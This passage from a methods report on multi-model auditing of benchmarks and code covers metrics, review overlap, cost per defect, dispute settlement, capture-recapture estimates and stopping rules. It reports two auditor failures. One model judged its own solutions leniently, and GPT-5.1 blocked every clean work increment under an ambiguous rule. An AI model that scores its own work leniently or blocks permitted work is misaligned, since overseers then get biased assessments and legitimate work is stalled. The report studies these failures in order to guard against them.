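Studies could disagree because they use different metrics, even if every figure were correct. Stone's conclusion rests on recall, which adding another reviewer cannot lower. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* judges combinations by F1, which also penalizes false alarms. In the toy audit, the same union raises A's recall but lowers its F1.

The higher a model's starting F1, the more often a second model's extra findings must be right to raise it. On the small changes with planted bugs, Haiku's F1 was 0.85, so more than 42% of the extra findings would have to be right. In *SWR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash started with an F1 of 15.3%, so the threshold would be below 8%, which almost any competent second review would meet.

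*SWR-Bench* runs a review tool several times on a pull request and has a model combine the reports, keeping valid points and discarding wrong ones, rather than taking a plain union. Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised recall from 13.9% to 30.4%. Precision, inferred from the published F1, stayed at about 17%, apparently because the merging model removed false alarms.

Flash both wrote and merged these reviews, so the gain did not require a second model, though merging reviews by different models also improved F1. Five merged Flash reviews reached an F1 of 20.5% at $3.68 per thousand pull requests, compared with 19.4% at $5.86 for one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five merged Pro reviews reached 23.8%. Beyond five reviews, the gains became smaller while the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of reviews.

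Even the best of these lists has low measured precision. The reference set contains only issues that human reviewers raised and the benchmark's creators verified, so a correct comment about anything else counts as a false alarm. Every comment on the 500 pull requests with no known issue also counts as a false alarm.

### What counts as finding the same thing

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* argues that its five models mostly detect the same bugs, since all of them found something in 55 of the 150 samples. This counts samples, so models that found different bugs in the same sample still appear to agree. Most of the 55 are probably small changes with one planted bug, where the models would have found the same bug, but that is little evidence about larger changes. In another 76 samples, only some of the models found something.

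Zhang and colleagues counted individual comments, and the models seemed to overlap very little. Six models reviewed the pull requests through two review systems, a language model removed duplicate comments, and more than 80 software engineers checked the rest. Of the 1,145 valid comments from models, 1,027 came from only one model, 107 from two and 11 from three.

The same paper's later tests suggest far more overlap. Five of the six models reviewed the pull requests again, seeing each block of changed lines with the title and description but no other code. Each recovered between 27% and 47% of the 1,505 comments. These percentages add up to 181%, so on average 1.8 of the five models found each comment, compared with 0.85 of six in the original records.

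Even if the five models had worked independently, about 380 of the comments would be expected to be found by at least three of them, compared with the 11 on record. The models can't have produced this result just by repeating their own earlier comments, because the original records contain too few.

The review system may explain much of the difference. The Claude Code agent was one of the two systems that produced the original comments. When the five models ran in that agent during the later tests, they wrote few comments, and their recalls added up to only 27%. Short lists rarely overlap, even if the models can find the same defects. Deduplication may also have missed some matches. The count of 11 therefore applies to one set of lists and is a poor measure of how differently the models review code.

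### Reference sets made from the reviewers' own findings

If a reference set consists of everything the panel found, the panel's recall is 100% by definition. In the toy audit, such a set would contain defects 1 to 9, so the union would score 100% instead of 90%, and defect 10, which the panel missed, would go unnoticed.

Stone's results have this limitation, which the paper acknowledges. Two to four models reviewed each artifact, and a person then decided which findings were real, starting from drafts by a Claude model. Seven of the eight model versions caught 47% to 64% of the confirmed issues in the artifacts they reviewed, and Gemini 3.1 caught 15%. Their recall against all the real defects was probably lower, since the confirmed issues include almost nothing that the whole panel missed. But if the person accepted a false finding from one model, it would count as a defect that all the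 others missed.

Stone also reports that average coverage rises from 33.6% with one provider to 57.1% with two, a relative increase of 70%. These figures count an issue as missed even if the provider never reviewed the artifact containing it. For example, Moonshot's Kimi k2.6 found 47 of the 100 issues in the artifacts it reviewed, but its coverage is calculated as 47 of 154. Some of the apparent benefit of adding a second provider therefore comes from it reviewing artifacts that the first did not.

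A second review adds a good deal, though less than the coverage figures suggest. Artifacts that both models reviewed give a fairer estimate. On the artifacts they shared, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-max together found 67 issues, including 30 that both found. Each found 48.5 on average, so the pair found 38% more than one model. The increase was 48% for GPT-5.5 and Kimi. By the same calculation, it was 42% for Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment, where the errors did not come from the reviewers' lists.

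Stone's records include no case of the same model reviewing an unchanged artifact more than once, so they cannot show how much of this gain requires a different provider. The paper acknowledges this limit but still advises teams to prefer several providers over repeated passes by one model.

The *AACR-Bench* records also include 391 issues from human reviewers. Only 31 of these (8%) also appeared in any of the six models' comments, though strict removal of duplicates may have hidden some matches. A panel's coverage can still look nearly complete when measured against its own findings, even if the panel finds little of what people noticed independently.

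Allowing for these differences, the four studies largely agree that more reviews find more defects and that precision depends on how false alarms are handled. They do not establish that adding a different model helps more than running the same one again. Testing this requires giving one model as many runs as the panel has members, with the same harness, matching rule and independent reference set. The comparison should include repeated runs of the panel's strongest member, since Song's clear advantage over two Claude reviews became uncertain against two GPT-5.4 reviews. It should also report false alarms. If prices differ widely, equal spending is a better basis for comparison than equal numbers of calls.

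### Choosing a rule by the cost of mistakes

The best rule depends on how harmful a missed defect is compared with a false alarm. The table applies three ratios of these harms to the toy audit, with each false alarm counted as 1 unit.

| List | False alarms | Missed defects | Total cost if a miss costs 0.5 | Total cost if a miss costs 1.5 | Total cost if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
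| A alone | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| B alone | 7 | 3 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 22 |
| Union | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| Vote (both must report) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 30 |

The vote is best when a miss is less serious than a false alarm. A alone is best when a miss is between 1 and about 2.3 times as serious, and above that the union is best. The exact limits apply only to this example, but a team can calculate its own from a sample of checked findings. Adding another auditor's findings is worthwhile if the extra defects found, multiplied by the harm of missing one, outweigh the extra false alarms, multiplied by the burden of checking one.

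The union is usually the better choice for a benchmark audit, since false alarms are quick to check and a missed defect stays in the benchmark. Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 unmatched BIXBench findings in under an hour.

Votes make more sense than unions when a finding triggers an automatic action, such as blocking a code change. In the *CrossAudit* experiment, the GPT auditor blocked every increment of work, so none would have passed under a union rule. Requiring both auditors to object would have let through anything the more lenient one approved, including any defective work.

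Merging suits a reader who will look at only a short list, provided the team checks a sample of the findings that the merging model discards. If the reader can review the whole union, the list can keep every finding and show how many auditors reported it. The reader can then start with the findings that have the most support and still reach those that only one auditor reported.

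## Choosing the auditors, settling disputes and deciding when to stop

Each auditor added to a panel costs money to run, and its findings take time to check. Before a full audit, a team should therefore pilot the candidates on artifacts with known defects to see what each would add to the team's existing findings.

### The pilot

Some pilot artifacts should contain more than one defect. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, two auditors checked financial agents' work that contained two planted rule violations. Depending on the kind of task, they reported exactly one of the two in 62% to 100% of cases and both in at most 33%. One auditor, GLM-5, never reported both in sixty trading tasks. A pilot with one defect per artifact would have hidden this weakness. An earlier answer key for the study listed only one of the two violations, so correct reports of the other counted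 as false alarms. Someone should therefore read the findings that don't match a pilot's answer key before rejecting an auditor for low precision.

Other pilot artifacts should have no known defects. Mahmud recommends measuring how often a reviewer rejects correct work, because this failure is the most likely to make the reviewer unusable. In the same tests of hardware reviewers, asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change.

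A pilot with too many defective artifacts makes auditors look more precise than they will be in practice. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured how often six reviewers rejected correct and faulty short functions. At those rates, about 12% of rejections would be of correct code if 30% of functions were faulty, rising to 35% if only 10% were faulty. A team should therefore measure error rates on defective and clean artifacts separately, then calculate precision for the defect rate it expects.

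### Choosing auditors by what they add

The useful figure for each candidate is the cost of one more confirmed defect:

cost per new defect = (c + wh) / d

Here c is the price of running the auditor, h is the hours needed to check its findings, w is the cost of each hour, and d is the number of confirmed defects it finds that the current panel missed. The team adds the candidate with the lowest figure, recalculates the figure for the others, and continues until a new defect costs more than it is worth. The candidates should include another run of an auditor already on the panel.

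An auditor's solo score can be a poor guide to d. The table gives Tu and colleagues' results for each of the twelve confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, in the setting where the auditors also saw an agent's program. The totals for pairs are this report's own calculations.

| Auditors | Exact matches (of 12) | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 8 | $0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | $3.10 |
| Flash and GPT-5.4 | 11 | $4.05 |
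| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | $10.94 |
| Opus and GPT-5.4 | 12 | $14.04 |
| Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $16.76 |
| Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | $17.70 |
| All five | 12 | $27.57 |

Sonnet matches ten defects alone, but Opus also matches all ten, so adding Sonnet to Opus gains nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest solo score of the five, with seven matches, but it fully matches the one defect that Opus matches only partially. GPT-5.4 also fully matches that defect and costs less. Flash and GPT-5.4 together match as many defects as Opus at well under half the price.

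These differences are based on one or two defects from single runs. A real pilot needs more defects, and a second set of artifacts to confirm the choice of panel, because the best of many possible panels will look better on the pilot than it really is.

Checking the findings can cost more than running the models. On BIXBench, Opus alone cost $5.98 and all five models cost $14.38, so the seven extra issues that the union matched exactly cost $1.20 each in model fees. But they came with 317 extra findings to check. Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 unmatched findings in under an hour, and at that pace the extra findings would take up to 70 minutes. If an hour of checking costs $60, each extra issue costs about $11, nearly nine tenths of it for labour. By the same calculation, each of Opus's own 13 issues costs about $1.60.

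The hour spent sorting may understate the work, because most findings were easy to dismiss and sorting a finding does not confirm it. The 24 serious findings among the 272 reduced to five possible defects, and any one model except Flash may have reported all five. So although the larger panel found more of the experts' issues, it probably added few or none of these five.

### When an auditor reviews its own model's work

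The strongest available auditor is sometimes the model that produced the artifact. Ren and colleagues faced this problem when three models both wrote solutions and looked for shortcuts in them. They compared three panels with the judgments of human experts:

| Panel | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Majority of three, including the solution's author | 77.7% |
| The two other models, which must both flag the solution | 75.4% |
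| Majority of three, with DeepSeek-V3.2 replacing the author | 72.7% |

Including GPT-5.2, which wrote the solutions, improved the panel's agreement with the experts, even though it had been mildly lenient towards its own work. The gain over using just the other two models was only about seven solutions in 300, and it could come from adding a third vote rather than from GPT-5.2 having written the solutions. But adding the weaker DeepSeek model as the third vote made the panel worse, so the quality of the extra judge matters.

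Ren and colleagues nevertheless excluded the author from the panel, because they wanted to compare models and a model that judged its own solutions leniently would distort the ranking. Excluding the author creates a different distortion, because a solution by one of the three panel members must be flagged by both remaining auditors, while a solution by any other model needs flags from only two of the three. In the sample that all three auditors judged, about 22% of the solutions were flagged by both Gemini and Claude, and 29.5% were flagged by at least two of the three. Ren and colleagues therefore used a single outside judge for each developer's models when they compared successive versions.

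If the aim is only to find defects, findings from the model that wrote the artifact can stay in the combined list, since a person will check them. That model should not vote on whether to dismiss a complaint about its own work. *CrossAudit* is stricter and requires an auditor from a different developer, which sees the submitted files but not the prompts or reasoning behind them. It presents this as a precaution, noting that according to later research, much of models' apparent preference for their own output comes from real differences in quality.

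### Scripts, models and an ambiguous rule

The *CrossAudit* experiment had two model auditors, a set of Claude agents and GPT-5.1, check work for 43 planted defects. It also ran fixed scripts on the same work. Strict scoring also required the auditor to get the defect's location right. The "by chance" columns show each auditor's average score after its reports were randomly reassigned to the wrong increments.

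| Auditor | Caught, lenient | By chance | Caught, strict | By chance | Clean increments blocked (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 17 | 4.8 | 17 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Claude | 38 | 22.4 | 38 | 16.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | 31.8 | 37 | 24.4 | 10 |

The scripts caught all twelve defects of the types assigned to them, plus five others, without blocking any clean work. The models caught 21 to 24 more defects than the scripts, so scripts can't replace the models. Under lenient scoring, GPT-5.1 was credited with three more defects than Claude, with a 95% interval from −2 to 8. GPT-5.1 would have kept much of its score even if its reports had been matched to the wrong work.

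The experiment is exploratory. The list of planted defects was public from the start, a mistake that a model from another developer found when it audited the project.

GPT-5.1's false blocks seem to come largely from one ambiguous rule, which required "each numeric entry" in a results file to have a unit and a source. One part of every file, which recorded whether a calculation had converged, gave units but no sources. GPT-5.1 applied the rule literally and objected. Claude, like the people who wrote the scripts, took the rule to cover only the scientific results. No test could settle the disagreement, because both auditors had the facts right. The people who wrote the rule had to clarify what they meant, and they narrowed its scope.

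### Settling a disputed finding

When the dispute is about facts, the best method is the one that depends least on a model's judgment.

1. Run a test or script. While preparing a later study, the *CrossAudit* team told an auditor to convert units before claiming that two numbers disagreed. On five clean increments it used the right constant and the right inputs but got the multiplication wrong, by up to twenty times the discrepancy it was judging. A four-line script gave the correct answer every time. If an auditor proposes a repair, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* advises trying it on the case the auditor cited before applying it.
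2. Read the cited lines. This settles claims about what a file contains, such as a missing column or a wrong file name.
3. Ask an expert, or the artifact's maintainers, when the answer depends on what a competent person would assume. The question should be narrow, because experts make mistakes too. Ren and colleagues' experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems were themselves defective, and two of these had led the auditor to accuse a solution wrongly.
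4. Count votes only if none of this is possible, and record the finding as unconfirmed.

The five possible defects that Tu and colleagues found in BIXBench need different methods. Tu and colleagues read the files themselves, but the other checks in the table are suggestions.

| Possible defect | Check |
|---|---|
| The grading code removes a minus sign | Submit the right answer with and without the sign |
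| A range of accepted answers is reversed | Read the range, then submit a value inside it |
| The question is about a jackdaw, but the expected answer seems to be for a zebra finch | Compare the question with the reference solution's data |
| The question asks for a filter on adjusted p-values that the reference solution omits | Add the filter and see whether the answer changes |
| The reference solution drops samples KL3 and WL3 | Restore them, then ask an expert whether solvers should have known to drop them |

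Asking the same model again is a weak way to settle a dispute. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, reviewers rechecked 167 correct programs they had rejected and accepted only 28. Mahmud recommends sending disagreements between hardware reviewers to a simulator instead of resampling one model.

The evidence on letting models discuss a finding is limited and mixed. *The Star Chamber*, a 2026 post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a tool that shows each model an anonymous summary of the others' comments. Its developer reports that models often change their positions and believes they respond to good arguments, but gives no measurements. In an earlier pilot by Song, models that could see previous conclusions agreed with them. If a team uses discussion, it should first save each model's independent list of findings, because agreement reached after discussion is not independent.

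*CrossAudit* limits how long a dispute can last, since two models could otherwise go on correcting each other indefinitely. A person can send a disputed finding back to the auditor once, with reasons, and the auditor must withdraw or uphold it. If the finding still blocks the work after a set number of revisions, three by default, a person decides.

*The Star Chamber* uses votes only to sort the findings and leaves the decision to the user. Its developer says comments from a single model are sometimes the most valuable. Severity labels are a weak guide to what to check first. In Song's experiment, outside models labelled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of their unmatched ones. Checking only the severe findings would have raised the share of correct ones from 28% to about 33%, but missed 30% of the correct findings.

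### Estimating how many defects remain

Capture-recapture can estimate how many defects no auditor found. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the use of capture-recapture in software inspection to 1992. That year Eick, Loader and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*, treated the defects that each inspector found as a separate catch. They applied the method to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs. The reviews couldn't show whether the estimates were right, because nobody knew the true number of defects.

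If two auditors find n₁ and n₂ defects, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Song's experiment allows a check because the number of planted errors is known. In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The formula gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Chapman's version, which corrects for small counts, also gives 102:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 57 × 65 / 36 − 1 ≈ 102

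This estimate is calculated here from Song's published counts and is not Song's own. The two models found 85 different errors, so the estimate implies that only 17 remained. Song had planted 150, so 65 actually remained.

The formula underestimates the total because the models tended to find the same errors. Claude found 55% of the errors that GPT-5.4 found, so the formula treats Claude as having found 55% of all errors. But Claude found only 24% of the errors that GPT-5.4 missed, and 37% overall. The estimate is even worse when the same model does both reviews. Song's two Claude reviews together found 64 errors, which gives an estimated total of 71 or 77, depending on which later run was the second review.

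Software researchers met the same problem with human inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults because real inspections don't meet its assumptions. Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested several versions on requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. They recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. More inspectors also help, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Four language models may not be enough, though, if they tend to miss the same defects.

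False findings and failed matches instead push the estimate up. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, compare false matches to the "ghost" animals created by errors in genetic identification. A ghost adds to the count of one catch but never appears in another. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had each reported 20 false errors that the other did not, and nobody had removed them, the estimate would have risen from 102 to 182. With about 13 each, it would have come close to the true 150, but only because two mistakes cancelled out. People should therefore confirm and match the findings before using the formula.

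The overlap between lists can't show whether the auditors share a blind spot, so a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) also cites a study of language models counting label errors, where valid intervals were too wide to improve on a simple count. If the estimate is far above the number of confirmed defects and the matching is sound, the audit should probably continue. But many defects may remain even when the estimate is close to that number.

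### When to stop

A common rule is to stop when a full pass finds nothing new. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* stopped after one clean pass, in its ninth round, but recommends requiring two in a row because an auditor's output varies. Even two clean passes are weak evidence that no defects remain, since two independent passes that each have a 30% chance of finding a defect will both miss it 49% of the time.

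If a new auditor finds few additional errors, that doesn't prove the list is complete either. The third model in Song's experiment added only two errors, although 63 were still missing. Dong found that repeated readings of code flagged fewer and fewer additional defective functions, but the total did not level off enough to meet the standard set in advance. Dong therefore doesn't claim a limit, and reports the false alarms along with the defects found.

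The more practical rule is to stop when finding and confirming another defect is likely to cost more than it is worth. That point may come late for a benchmark that many laboratories will use. The team should set the limit before the audit and report that it stopped because of cost, without implying that no defects remain.

A clean result applies only to the version audited. In a chemistry project that used a variant of *CrossAudit*, findings per audit fell from seven to zero over the first seven audits, then settled at about one to three as new work arrived. Repairs also need checking, since they can change what a benchmark measures. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair.

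### Reporting checklist

Besides the records for each run, a report on a multi-model audit should give:

- the pilot artifacts, how the team knew their defects, and the share that were clean
- every auditor the team tried, including those it rejected, with the new confirmed defects, model cost and checking time each one added
- any auditor that reviewed its own model's work, and whether it had a vote
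- the number of findings settled by a test, by reading the files, by an expert and by a vote, and the number still unresolved
- the stopping rule, when the team chose it, and what the last pass found
- for any estimate of remaining defects, the size of each confirmed list, the overlap and the formula
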